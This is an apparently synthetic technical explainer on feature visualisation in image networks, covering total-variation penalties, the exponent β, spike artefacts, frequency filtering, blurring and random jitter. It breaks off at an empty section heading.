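# Total variation and random jitter as stand-ins for natural images in neural network visualisation

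## What is feature visualisation, and why does it need a stand-in for natural images?

Feature visualisation is a group of methods for finding out what one part of an image-recognition network responds to. A researcher picks the part, and a computer searches for an image that makes it respond strongly. Without other constraints, the search tends to return something close to television static. Researchers therefore add rules that steer it towards images resembling photographs. These rules are rough substitutes for an exact description of such images, which nobody can write down. Two of the oldest are total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, and jitter, which shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each step of the search.

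### Units and gradients

Most of these networks are convolutional. They take an image as a grid of numbers and pass it through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. A filter slides over the layer's input, and at every position it multiplies the numbers under it by its weights and adds up the products, so the total is high where the input resembles the filter's pattern. Further operations set negative totals to zero, and pooling layers shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last layers combine everything into one score per class, such as "banana" or "ostrich". Training adjusts the weights over a large set of labelled photographs until the scores match the labels.

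One filter's outputs across the image form a channel, and each output is a neuron. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) examined a near copy of AlexNet, a widely used network with 60 million weights. Its fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels of 13 × 13 neurons. One of those channels responded to human and animal faces, although they had trained the network on ImageNet, a photograph collection with no class for faces. Feature visualisation should reveal facts of this kind. Its target may be a neuron, a whole channel or a class score (Christopher Olah and colleagues, *Feature Visualization*, 2017). Here, "unit" means any of the three.

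An alternative is to search a collection of real photographs for the ones that activate the unit most. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes the problem with this approach. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch, and the collection may not contain an image that would settle the question. An image built from scratch for the unit avoids this problem, at least in principle, because everything in it is there to increase the activation.

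Building such an image requires a gradient. The activation is a function of the pixel values, and the gradient lists how fast the activation rises as each value rises. It has the same shape as the image, which for the network of Yosinski and colleagues means 227 × 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers. A single backward pass through the network, called backpropagation, computes all of them. Training uses backpropagation to change the weights, but *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains that visualisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

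### Activation maximisation and inversion

Write x for an image and a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit. Activation maximisation is the problem

x̂ = arg max a(x),

where "arg max" stands for the image at which a(x) is largest. No formula solves this for a deep network, whose activation can have many separate peaks, so the computer starts from random pixels and climbs. Each step replaces the current image by

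xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a/∂x,

with the gradient taken at xₜ and a small step size ε.

To illustrate one step, suppose a unit takes three pixels as input and has activation 2x₁ − x₂, so the third pixel has no influence. All three pixels start at 0.5, which gives an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of (2, −1, 0). With ε = 0.1, the first pixel brightens to 0.7, the second darkens to 0.4 and the third stays at 0.5, which raises the activation to 1.0. In a real network the gradient depends on the image, so the computer has to recompute it at every step.

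More steps in this toy example would keep raising the activation without limit by driving the pixels to absurd values. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which named activation maximisation, prevented this by rescaling the pixel values after every step so that their overall size matched the average for the training examples. For a unit in the first layer, which computes a weighted sum of pixels, the image that maximises activation under that constraint is the unit's own filter.

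Inversion sets a different target. Let Φ(x) be the representation of x, meaning all the activations of some layer. A researcher takes a photograph x₀, records Φ₀ = Φ(x₀), and then searches for an image with the same record:

x̂ = arg min ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖².

The double bars denote the ordinary length of a list of numbers, so the fraction measures how far the new record is from the old one, relative to the old one's size. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used this to study what information a layer keeps. They started from random noise, so the record was their only source of information about the photograph. From the 1,000 numbers at the end of one network, they obtained five visibly different reconstructions of the same photograph. All five give practically the same 1,000 numbers, so the network has discarded the information that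 distinguishes them.

Inversion and activation maximisation use the same method and fail in the same way. Replacing the distance with −a(x) turns inversion into activation maximisation.

### Why the free search ends in noise

Nguyen and colleagues ran activation maximisation without any restriction for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The unit became highly active and the network classified the image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine coloured noise. According to Yosinski and colleagues, such images usually contain extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and copies of common motifs with no overall arrangement. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which visualises directions in a layer's activations instead of single units, also reports that naive optimisation often gives high-frequency artefacts.

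Part of the reason is that there are so many possible images. With 256 brightness levels for each of 154,587 values, the number of possible images has more than 370,000 digits. The ImageNet training set that Simonyan and colleagues used contains 1.2 million images. Training forces the network to give sensible scores on photographs but does not constrain its behaviour on other images. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, call such networks "unspecified" outside the natural images used to train them. A search that starts from random pixels starts outside the natural images, and nothing in the formula a(x) steers it towards them.

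Adversarial examples show that networks can also respond strongly to inputs that are not natural images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by adding a small, carefully built change to a real one, with the aim of getting a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make the network give it a label of their choice. AlexNet had classified a range of photographs correctly, but labelled them "ostrich" after changes that averaged 0.0065 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, notes that on ImageNet the human eye could not tell the altered images from the originals.

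The direction of a change to an image matters much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits. People could hardly read the results, but the classifier still got 51% right. Changes computed to cause errors brought accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of only about 0.06. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 154,587 values, with weights of size 0.1, and every value changes by 0.01. If every change has the sign that increases the sum, the sum rises by about 155. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.4. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Yosinski and colleagues, citing Goodfellow and colleagues, attribute the abundance of unnatural images with extreme activations to networks behaving almost linearly over short distances. At every step, gradient ascent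 changes each pixel in the direction that increases the unit's activation. The search for an adversarial example is nearly the same procedure, but its target is a wrong label instead of a high activation.

This explains why an unreadable pattern can work, but not why it is so fine-grained. Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative explanation based on the first layer. In the networks they measured, the five edge filters tuned to the slowest changes across the image had an average activation of 90, while the five tuned to the fastest averaged 5.4, probably because photographs contain more energy in slow changes than in fast ones. To use both kinds of information, the second layer may need larger weights on the filters for fast changes, whose activations are weaker. The gradient travels back through the same weights, so it would push the pixels harder towards fine patterns than towards broad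 ones. *Feature Visualization* attributes the fine patterns more to the way layers skip positions as they shrink the image, but says the cause is not fully understood.

Noise was not a problem at first. Erhan and colleagues worked with digits of 28 × 28 pixels and patches of natural images only 12 pixels wide. They constrained only the overall magnitude of the pixel values, and got patterns that they found interpretable even for units in the third layer. Nine random starting points mostly led to roughly the same pattern. The pictures might have been cleaner because the images were so small, or because the networks had learned to model or reconstruct images instead of classifying them. The experiments do not separate these two explanations.

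### A penalty as a statement about probable images

The common remedy is to subtract something from the activation:

x̂ = arg max [a(x) − R(x)].

R(x) is the regulariser, a number that is large for images the researcher wants to avoid. Each step now follows the gradient of a(x) upwards and that of R(x) downwards. Simonyan and colleagues used R(x) = λ‖x‖², the sum of the squared pixel values multiplied by a weight λ, where a pixel value of zero stands for the average of the training photographs. In the three-pixel toy example, the activation no longer grows without limit, because the search settles where the two gradients are equal, at x = (1/λ, −1/(2λ), 0). A larger λ gives a fainter picture of the same pattern. Yosinski and colleagues instead write the regulariser as an operation applied to the image between steps, such as a slight blur, and point out that this form allows restrictions that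 no penalty R(x) could express.

The subtraction has a reading in terms of probability, which Nguyen and colleagues develop. Let p(x) be the probability of meeting image x in the world, and p(y | x) the probability that the network assigns to class y on seeing x. By Bayes' rule,

log p(x | y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) + constant.

The most probable image of class y is the one that maximises the right-hand side. In a(x) − R(x), the activation a(x) takes the place of log p(y | x) and the penalty R(x) takes the place of −log p(x). Every regulariser is therefore an assumption about which images are common, namely that an image x has probability proportional to exp(−R(x)). This assumption is the natural-image prior.

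Simonyan's penalty looks weak as a prior. It amounts to assuming that each pixel's value is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on the average, and a typical image drawn this way looks like television static. The penalty therefore discourages extreme values but not noise as such, which fits the judgement of Yosinski and colleagues that it gave only slightly discernible images for the last layers. A prior has to take into account how pixels relate to their neighbours to make noise improbable, and total variation is about the simplest way to do so.

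This probabilistic reading is only approximate, because the activation of a unit in a middle layer is not the logarithm of a probability. Even for class outputs, which do have probabilities, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score, because a class's probability can be raised just by making the other classes less likely. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that suits any unit. It weights each natural image by its activation, giving a distribution proportional to p(x) · exp(γ · a(x)), where γ sets how much the activation counts. Activation maximisation with a penalty looks for a peak of something like this distribution. A peak need not resemble a typical image from the distribution. Under both the size penalty and total variation, for example, the most probable image is blank when no activation is being maximised.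 Zhou and colleagues also object that the distribution implied by a hand-made penalty can differ from that of natural images, and that this difference produces artefacts in the pictures.

### The natural pre-image

In mathematics, the pre-image of a value is the set of inputs that a function maps to it. Mahendran and Vedaldi coined the narrower term "natural pre-image" for a natural-looking image whose representation has some notable property. The representation may match that of a given photograph (inversion) or have a high value for one unit (activation maximisation).

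They give two reasons for excluding images that are not natural. First, people apply these networks to natural images, so there is "comparatively little interest" in how the networks behave on anything else. Second, a network trained to classify discards much of the low-level detail that a viewer needs to make sense of a picture, and restricting the search to natural images restores some of it. The first reason depends on the purpose of the study, since someone studying attacks on a classifier is interested in exactly the excluded images. The limitation of the second is that the restored detail comes from the prior, so it is not evidence about the network.

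The restriction to natural images also helped explain an apparent contradiction. Several studies had recovered recognisable photographs from representations, which suggests that representations keep much of the information in an image. Others had shown that invisible changes to an image could alter its representation almost arbitrarily. Mahendran and Vedaldi argued in 2014 that the second result depends on structured high-frequency noise "very unlikely to occur in natural images". On their account, a representation can be informative and stable for natural images but erratic for all others.

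This leaves open how to confine the search to natural images. Both papers acknowledge that modelling the set of such images is hard, so they use simple priors "as a proxy". Such a proxy may let through images that no camera would take, and it may penalise features that are common in photographs, such as sharp edges.

### From 2009 to 2015

Searching for the inputs of a trained network is older than deep learning, and Mahendran and Vedaldi trace it back at least to work on early neural networks by Linden and colleagues. Modern work starts with a June 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues, who restricted the image only by fixing its norm. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, as far as they knew for the first time, and replaced the fixed norm with a penalty on large norms. They started from a blank image and added the average training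 photograph to the result.

Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced total variation to neural network visualisation in November 2014, using it for inversion. They combined it with a penalty on large pixel values, similar to Simonyan's but steeper. The following year, Yosinski and colleagues used blurring to similar effect in activation maximisation, along with rules that set unimportant pixels to zero. They chose their settings after looking through the results of 300 random combinations.

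Jitter began as a practical device for making attractive images, without a theory behind it. On 18 June 2015, three Google engineers, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), described in *Inceptionism* how they started from noise and adjusted the image towards "banana". They wrote that this does not work very well by itself, but does when the image is required to have statistics like those of natural images, "such as neighboring pixels needing to be correlated". The post does not mention random shifts. These appear in the program that the same engineers released on 1 July with *DeepDream* (2015), which exaggerated whatever a whole layer responded to in a given picture. A copy of the program, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, lists "offset image by a random jitter" first among a few simple tricks for getting good images, and by default shifts the image by up to 32 pixels in each direction.

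In December 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi released the first version of their natural pre-image paper, which combined total variation and jitter in one objective and used it for both inversion and activation maximisation. They credited the jitter to the Google engineers.

The combination is still used, now on a kind of unit that did not exist then. *SALVE* (2025) visualises features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It starts from random noise and uses gradient ascent to maximise the feature's activation minus a size penalty and a total-variation penalty, transforming the image at random before each step.

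## What does a total-variation penalty do to an image?

A total-variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels over the whole image. The penalty is zero for a uniform grey picture, small for a large object with a clean outline, and very large for television static. An exponent, β, controls how the penalty grows with the size of a difference. The original form, with β = 1, keeps edges sharp. Mahendran and Vedaldi settled on β = 2, which blurs them.

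### The formula

Mahendran and Vedaldi start from an idealised image without pixels, a function f(u, v) that gives the brightness at horizontal position u and vertical position v. Its penalty is

Rᵦ(f) = ∫∫ [ (∂f/∂u)² + (∂f/∂v)² ]^(β/2) du dv.

Here ∂f/∂u is the rate at which brightness changes moving sideways, and ∂f/∂v is the rate moving down. The square root of the bracket is the rate at each point in the direction where brightness changes fastest. Raising the bracket to the power β/2 therefore gives this rate to the power β, and the double integral adds it up over the image. When β = 1, the integral is the total variation of f.

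A digital image has a value xᵢ,ⱼ for the pixel in row i and column j, and differences between neighbours take the place of the rates:

Rᵦ(x) = Σᵢ,ⱼ [ (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² ]^(β/2).

Each pixel contributes one term, which combines its differences from the pixel to its right and the pixel below. For a single row of pixels, the penalty is the sum of |xⱼ₊₁ − xⱼ|^β. For a colour image, it is the sum of the penalties for the three colours. The search maximises a(x) − λRᵦ(x) or, for inversion, minimises the distance between representations plus λRᵦ(x), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In their later paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi also divide the penalty by the number of pixels and by a typical steepness, so that a reasonable image scores about 1 whatever its size.

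The penalty depends only on differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is zero for a uniform image of any brightness and cannot stop the whole picture from drifting towards white or black. At β = 1 it cannot limit contrast either. Doubling all the differences doubles the penalty, but Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that it also doubles the activations in a network without normalisation layers. If the activation outweighs the penalty for a faint pattern, it therefore outweighs it for the same pattern at any contrast. At β = 2, doubling the differences quadruples the penalty, so the penalty eventually overtakes the activation as contrast increases. In both cases the search still needs a separate penalty on large pixel values.

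### A step, a ramp and noise

A single row of pixels is enough to show what β does. Suppose its brightness rises by 1 from left to right. The rise can happen in one step between two pixels, like the outline of an object, or in a ramp of ten steps of 0.1, like soft shading. For comparison, a simple form of noise is a row of 100 pixels that alternates between two values 0.1 apart, which gives 99 differences of 0.1.

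| Pattern | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step of height 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp of ten steps of 0.1 | 3.16 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Noise, 99 differences of 0.1 | 31.3 | 9.9 | 3.13 | 0.99 |

At β = 1, the step and the ramp have the same penalty, because the absolute differences add up to the total rise however many pixels it takes. The noise has almost ten times the penalty of the step, because its rises and falls all add to the sum. True total variation therefore distinguishes noise from an edge, even though the edge contains a much larger difference than any in the noise.

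At β = 2, the penalty is 0.99 for the noise and 1 for the edge. Squaring greatly shrinks the small differences and leaves the single difference of 1 unchanged. A penalty strong enough to remove this noise also acts on the edge, and the easiest way to reduce an edge's penalty is to widen it. A rise of 1 spread evenly over n pixels has a penalty of 1/n, so the ramp's penalty is a tenth of the step's, and a 100-pixel ramp's would be a hundredth.

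When β is below 1, the sharp step instead gets a lower penalty than the ramp. Such penalties fit the edges of real photographs better, but Mahendran and Vedaldi had a practical reason to avoid them that also applies to β = 1.

### The push on a single pixel

Gradient ascent never uses the cost itself, only the rate at which the cost changes with each pixel. In a row, the quadratic penalty gives

∂R₂/∂xⱼ = 2(xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁) + 2(xⱼ − xⱼ₊₁).

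The search moves against this gradient, so each step pulls the pixel towards the average of its two neighbours, with a force proportional to its distance from that average. In a full image the gradient is 8(xᵢ,ⱼ − m), where m is the average of the four adjacent pixels. True total variation gives

∂R₁/∂xⱼ = sign(xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁) + sign(xⱼ − xⱼ₊₁),

where "sign" is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. A pixel brighter than both neighbours has a gradient of 2, and a pixel darker than both has a gradient of −2. If its brightness lies between theirs, the two signs cancel and the penalty leaves it alone. Every pixel on a steady rise is in this position, whether the rise is gentle or abrupt.

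The quadratic penalty pulls a pixel down with a gradient of 0.04 if it stands 0.01 above both neighbours, and with a gradient of 2 if it stands 0.5 above them. True total variation pulls with a gradient of 2 in both cases. It can therefore flatten a faint bump completely, while the quadratic pull fades as the bump shrinks.

This difference determines whether a weak gradient from the unit can alter a flat background. At β = 1, a bright pixel can appear only if the unit's gradient at that pixel exceeds 2λ, and otherwise the background stays exactly flat. At β = 2, there is no threshold, and even a tiny gradient leaves a faint mark. According to Yosinski and colleagues, the gradient is generally non-zero at every pixel, including those outside the main object, so the whole picture fills with some pattern. They removed the weak parts by setting unimportant pixels to zero. They did not use true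 total variation, which has a similar threshold built in.

In two dimensions, a difference d contributes β · S^(β−2) · d to the gradient, where S is the local steepness. At β = 2 this is 2d. At β = 1 it is d/S, which is undefined where the image is flat, because S is zero there. Chen, Ranftl and Pock (2014), in *A bi-level view of inpainting*, avoid the division by zero in a common way, by adding a small constant ε² to the squared differences before taking the square root. When ε is small, the penalty on large differences barely changes, while differences much smaller than ε behave as they do under the quadratic penalty.

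### Where the penalty comes from

Total variation entered image processing through denoising, the task of recovering a true image from a noisy recording. *Rudin-Osher-Fatemi Total Variation Denoising using Split Bregman* (Getreuer, 2012) describes the usual form of the problem, in which a camera records the true image plus a random error at each pixel, drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. In *Nonlinear total variation based noise removal algorithms*, Rudin, Fatemi and Osher (1992) proposed looking for an image that is close to the recording and has a small total variation.

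Denoising is a special case of inversion. If the representation Φ(x) is the image itself, then matching a given representation while keeping R₁(x) small is the denoising method that Rudin and colleagues proposed. Mahendran and Vedaldi kept this scheme but used the layers of a network as Φ.

Chambolle, Caselles and colleagues (2009) explain the reasons for choosing total variation in their lecture notes, *An introduction to Total Variation for Image Analysis*. They add noise to an image of a white square on a dark background and try to restore it with two quadratic penalties. A penalty on the squared pixel values, the kind that Simonyan and colleagues later used for visualisation, does not remove the noise, because it multiplies the noisy picture by a constant and makes everything fainter. A penalty on squared slopes removes noise but also blurs the outline of the square. They prove that this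 blurring is unavoidable in the continuous case. If brightness rises by 1 over a distance w, the integral of the squared slope is at least 1/w, which grows without limit as w shrinks to zero, so an image with a perfectly sharp edge would have an infinite penalty.

Earlier researchers had dealt with edges explicitly. Donald and Stuart Geman added a switch between each pair of neighbouring pixels that turned off the smoothness penalty there and added a fixed penalty instead. David Mumford and Jayant Shah described a continuous version in which the added penalty is proportional to the length of the edges. Both methods preserve edges, but the functions they minimise have many local minima, and it is generally impossible to tell whether a solution is the best one. Total-variation denoising also allows edges, but its function has only one minimum, so there is only one solution.

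Chambolle and colleagues work through the simplest case by hand. The recording is a line of length 1 whose brightness jumps from 0 to 1 at its midpoint. They minimise λ times the total variation plus the summed squared distance from the recording. For λ below 0.5, the answer is λ on the left half and 1 − λ on the right half. With λ = 0.1, the jump runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so the edge stays sharp and in place but loses a fifth of its height. With λ at 0.5 or more, the whole line becomes a uniform 0.5. Under the quadratic penalty with λ = 0.01, the jump becomes a gradual slope, and at a distance of 0.1 from the midpoint the brightness still differs from the recording by about 0.18.

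The loss of height is a known defect. *On and beyond Total Variation regularisation in imaging* (2021), a review, reports loss of contrast even in recordings without noise. It gives more weight to staircasing, in which smooth shading turns into flat patches separated by false edges. This happens because the constant push can level small differences completely. *Some remarks on the staircasing phenomenon in total-variation based image denoising* (2014) describes how rapidly oscillating regions become large constant zones, and cites a proof by Mila Nikolova that links the effect to the points where the penalty has no derivative. *Adaptive double-phase Rudin–Osher–Fatemi denoising model* (2025) modifies the 1992 method to reduce staircasing. On a test picture of one square inside another, the modified method produces much less staircasing and leaves the edges of the inner square mostly intact.

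Two advantages of total variation in denoising do not carry over to neural networks. First, the penalty is still convex, but the network's activation is not, so the combined problem can have many local optima. Second, the noise in a photograph is random and fixed before restoration begins, whereas in feature visualisation the unit's gradient renews the fine patterns at every step. The penalty therefore has to outweigh that gradient throughout the search.

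### Spikes

With β = 1, Mahendran and Vedaldi found small isolated dots in their reconstructions, which they called "spikes". Subsampling causes these spikes. Many layers compute their output only at every second or fourth position, and pooling layers discard most of the values they receive. The match with the target representation can then depend heavily on a few positions, while the penalty alone determines the pixel values between them.

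The same situation occurs in inpainting, where a program fills in an image from a small share of its pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe spikes as a known problem there and cite an example by Chen and colleagues, who restored a portrait from a random 10% of its pixels.

To see why spikes incur a low penalty, suppose one pixel must have brightness h, distant pixels are 0, and the pixels around the bright one can take any value. If the surrounding pixels are all 0, three terms of the formula are non-zero. The bright pixel's own term contains two differences of size h, and the terms for the pixels to its left and above it contain one each. The total penalty is √2·h + h + h, or about 3.41h, at β = 1, and 2h² + h² + h² = 4h² at β = 2.

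Giving the spike's four neighbours the value h/4 softens it. With the other pixels fixed, this value minimises the quadratic penalty because it is the average of the four pixels around each neighbour, one bright and three dark. The steepest differences drop from h to 0.75h, but twelve new differences of h/4 appear around the outside. At β = 1 the penalty rises from 3.41h to about 4.70h, while at β = 2 it falls from 4h² to 3h². The quadratic penalty therefore favours softening the spike, while true total variation discourages it.

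In the one-dimensional example, a step and a ramp have the same penalty at β = 1, but in an image, a gentle slope around a pixel has a higher penalty than a spike. This follows from the co-area formula, a theorem that Chambolle and colleagues state: the total variation of an image equals the combined length of its contour lines, taken over all brightness levels. In one dimension, a contour is a single point, so widening a slope does not make it longer. In two dimensions, the contours around a bright pixel are closed loops, which get longer as the slope widens. The shortest loop that encloses the pixel runs tightly around it. Mahendran and Vedaldi explain the spikes in the same way. The sharpness of a change makes no difference along any path, so the penalty is lowest when the change is concentrated on a boundary with a small perimeter.

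Separate spikes can even have a lower penalty than a solid bright area. Suppose that nine pixels, in a 3 × 3 grid with a spacing of 4, must all have brightness h. At β = 1, the penalty is about 30.7h for nine separate spikes and about 35.4h for a solid bright square, 9 pixels wide, that covers all nine. A person would expect the square, even though its penalty is higher. For much larger areas, the solid square has the lower penalty, because the number of spikes grows with the area while the square's penalty grows only with its outline. The example is simpler than a real network, in which neighbouring filters overlap and few pixels are entirely free.

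### Choosing β = 2

With any β above 1, the penalty is higher for a change concentrated in one place than for the same change spread out. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared three values on a photograph of a spoonbill and saw spikes at β = 1 but not at 1.5 or 2. They chose β = 2 for most of their experiments. The calculation for the softened spike agrees with their comparison. At β = 1.5, giving the neighbours a value of h/4 lowers the penalty slightly, from 3.68 to 3.63 times h^1.5.

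Raising β from 1 to 2 blurs the image because it increases the penalty on edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe the image at β = 2 as "washed out". A value of 1.5 might have been a better compromise, since it also removed the spikes and, in the one-dimensional example, still penalises noise about three times as much as an edge. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the differences by eye and did not report a detailed comparison between 1.5 and 2.

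The choice also made the name inaccurate. The 2014 paper introduces the penalty as total variation and calls the version with β above 1 the V^β regulariser. According to a footnote in the later paper, the earlier paper's "TV norm" at β = 2 "is actually the quadratic norm". The quadratic norm is the penalty on squared slopes that blurred the white square in the lecture notes, and total variation became popular in image processing because it avoided that blur. A reader who sees "total variation" in a paper on feature visualisation therefore has to check the exponent. If it is 2, neither the results about preserved edges nor the warning about staircasing applies.

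The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because preserving edges helps little when an image is rebuilt from scattered points. Chen and colleagues compared three penalties for storing pictures as 5% of their pixels, with the pixels chosen to suit each penalty. Smoothed total variation gave no better restorations than the quadratic penalty on slopes and took about eight times as long to compute. A quadratic penalty on curvature, which uses a wider neighbourhood, did best on all three test pictures. However, a network layer constrains an image in a more complicated way than a set of stored pixels does.

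Blur also does more damage in some layers than in others. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted all 20 layers of a network for 100 photographs, at three strengths of the quadratic penalty, each ten times the one before. In the first layer, the average error in matching the representation rose from 10% at the weakest setting to 41% at the strongest, but in the last layer it rose only from 5.3% to 8.5%. A blurred image cannot match the fine detail recorded in the first layer, but the last layer has discarded most of that detail, so a smooth image matches it almost as well as a noisy one. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore used a penalty 100 times stronger for the last eight layers than for the first six.

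For those late layers, much of the images' clean appearance comes from the penalty. When it was lowered considerably, the search still matched the representation very accurately, but the images barely resembled natural ones. The penalties can also blank out parts of a picture. In another experiment, a photograph was reconstructed from only the central 5 × 5 positions of each layer. Regions that did not influence those positions went flat, and the visible part was sometimes much smaller than the area the layer could in theory take in. Flat regions in such pictures therefore mark places where the network's gradient was too weak to overcome the penalties.

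### The quadratic penalty as a filter on frequencies

At β = 2 the penalty has a simple description in terms of waves. Any row of pixels is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform gives the strength X(ω) of each one. The frequency ω is 2π divided by the wavelength in pixels. On a long wave, neighbouring pixels have nearly the same value, so their differences are small. On a short wave they are large. For a row of N pixels whose ends join up, the exact relation is

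R₂(x) = (1/N) Σ 4 sin²(ω/2) · |X(ω)|²,

where the sum runs over all frequencies. For small ω, the weight 4 sin²(ω/2) is almost equal to ω², so the cost of a wave grows roughly with the square of its frequency. In a full image, the weights for the horizontal and vertical frequencies add up.

A wave 100 pixels long has a weight of 0.0039, a wave 10 pixels long has 0.38, and a pattern that alternates at every pixel has 4. The penalty on the alternating pattern is therefore about 1,000 times the penalty on a 100-pixel wave of the same strength. The approximation ω² is no longer accurate for the alternating pattern, which has the shortest wavelength, because it gives 9.9 instead of 4.

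These weights also determine the finished picture. The search settles when the unit's gradient and the penalty's gradient balance. If A(ω) is the strength of the wave with frequency ω in the unit's gradient, the balance is

X(ω) = A(ω) / (2λ · 4 sin²(ω/2)).

The image is the unit's gradient with each frequency component divided by roughly the square of its frequency, so the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses fine patterns. Under the penalty on squared pixel values, X(ω) = A(ω)/(2λ), so all frequencies are scaled by the same factor, and a gradient dominated by fine patterns gives an image dominated by them too. The balance between gradient and penalty is hard to solve because the unit's gradient depends on the image, but it holds wherever the search converges.

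The description also shows why the quadratic penalty does not distinguish an edge from noise. A step has a single non-zero difference, and a single isolated value contains all frequencies equally. Half of the penalty on a step therefore comes from waves shorter than four pixels. Those waves make the edge sharp, and the penalty suppresses them most.

An edge differs from noise in how its waves line up. In a row of 100 pixels containing a step of height 1, shifting each wave sideways by a random amount doesn't change the waves' strengths, so the quadratic penalty stays at about 1. But the shifts turn the clean edge into about 100 random differences between neighbouring pixels, with a typical size of 0.1, and true total variation rises from 1 to about 8. Any penalty that depends only on the strengths of the waves has the same value before and after the shifts.

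### Blurring and bilateral filtering

Yosinski and colleagues blurred the image slightly between gradient steps, replacing each pixel with an average of its surroundings weighted by a bell curve of width σ. This multiplies a wave of frequency ω by exp(−σ²ω²/2), which is close to 1 − σ²ω²/2 when the blur is slight. A gradient descent step of size ε on the quadratic penalty multiplies the same wave by roughly 1 − 2ελω², so the two operations are nearly the same if σ² = 4ελ. *Feature Visualization* makes the general point that blurring amounts to a penalty on each frequency.

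A single blur with a width of one pixel leaves 99.8% of a 100-pixel wave, 82% of a 10-pixel wave and 0.7% of a pattern that alternates at every pixel. Sixteen blurs of width 0.5 have the same effect as one of width 2. Yosinski and colleagues blurred only at every fourth step because blurring takes more computation than their other rules. Of the four combinations of settings they recommend, the one without blur gave pictures full of fine patterns. The one with the widest blur, one pixel, gave broader shapes, and they considered it the best.

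They also wrote that total variation has a similar effect to blurring. This is true of the quadratic penalty that Mahendran and Vedaldi used in practice, but not of total variation in the strict sense, which leaves a clean edge sharp. *Feature Visualization* groups total variation and blurring as "frequency penalization" and notes that both discourage real edges along with noise.

A bilateral filter reduces this problem. It also replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, but a neighbour's weight depends on its difference in brightness as well as its distance. Suppose the brightness weight is exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the difference in brightness and s = 0.1. A neighbour that differs by 0.1 has a weight of 0.61, so faint noise averages out. A neighbour across an edge of height 1 has a weight of about 10⁻²², so it has almost no effect on the average and the edge stays sharp.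 *Feature Visualization* credits Tyka with using this filter together with jitter for visualisation in 2016, and describes it as a slight improvement on blurring.

Like true total variation, the bilateral filter keeps large steps and removes small fluctuations, but it relies only on the size of each difference. It leaves a pattern that alternates between 0 and 1 at every pixel almost unchanged, because it treats every difference as an edge. True total variation penalises the same pattern over 100 pixels 99 times as much as a single edge. Gradient ascent can produce such strong patterns if the unit keeps reinforcing them, so a bilateral filter works best when applied before they become strong.

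## What does randomly shifting the image do?

Jitter changes the gradient, because the program computes it for a randomly shifted copy of the image and then applies it to the original. Patterns that come from the network's fixed grid of positions therefore fall on different pixels at every step and largely cancel out, while those that come from an object in the picture move with the object and add up. A total-variation penalty, by contrast, acts on fine patterns only after the network's gradient has put them into the image.

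### The jitter objective

Mahendran and Vedaldi write jitter as a change to what the search optimises:

x̂ = arg min { R(x) + C · E_τ[ ℓ(Φ(jitter(x; τ)), Φ₀) ] }.

R(x) stands for their penalties on large pixel values and on neighbouring differences, and C is a weight. As before, ℓ is the distance from the target representation for inversion and the negative activation for activation maximisation. The shift τ = (τ₁, τ₂) consists of a horizontal and a vertical number of pixels, each drawn from 0, 1, …, T − 1 with equal probability, and E_τ is the average over all T² shifts. The shifted image is

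jitter(x; τ)(v, u) = x(v + τ₂, u + τ₁),

so the value that the network receives at row v and column u comes from τ₂ rows further down and τ₁ columns further right. For a single unit, and with C absorbed into the penalties, the search maximises

E_τ[ a(jitter(x; τ)) ] − R(x).

Computing the average exactly would take T² passes through the network at every step, or 64 passes for T = 8. Mahendran and Vedaldi instead draw one random shift per step. The gradient for that shift equals the gradient of the average plus an error that is zero on average, so over many small steps the search increases the average. Stochastic gradient descent trains networks on the same principle, using a few random photographs at a time.

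Their searches run for 300 steps. For inversion, they add 50 more steps with jitter switched off and the learning rate cut to a tenth. This slightly improves the match with the target representation but doesn't change the picture qualitatively, so they leave it out for activation maximisation.

### Cropping, wrapping and padding

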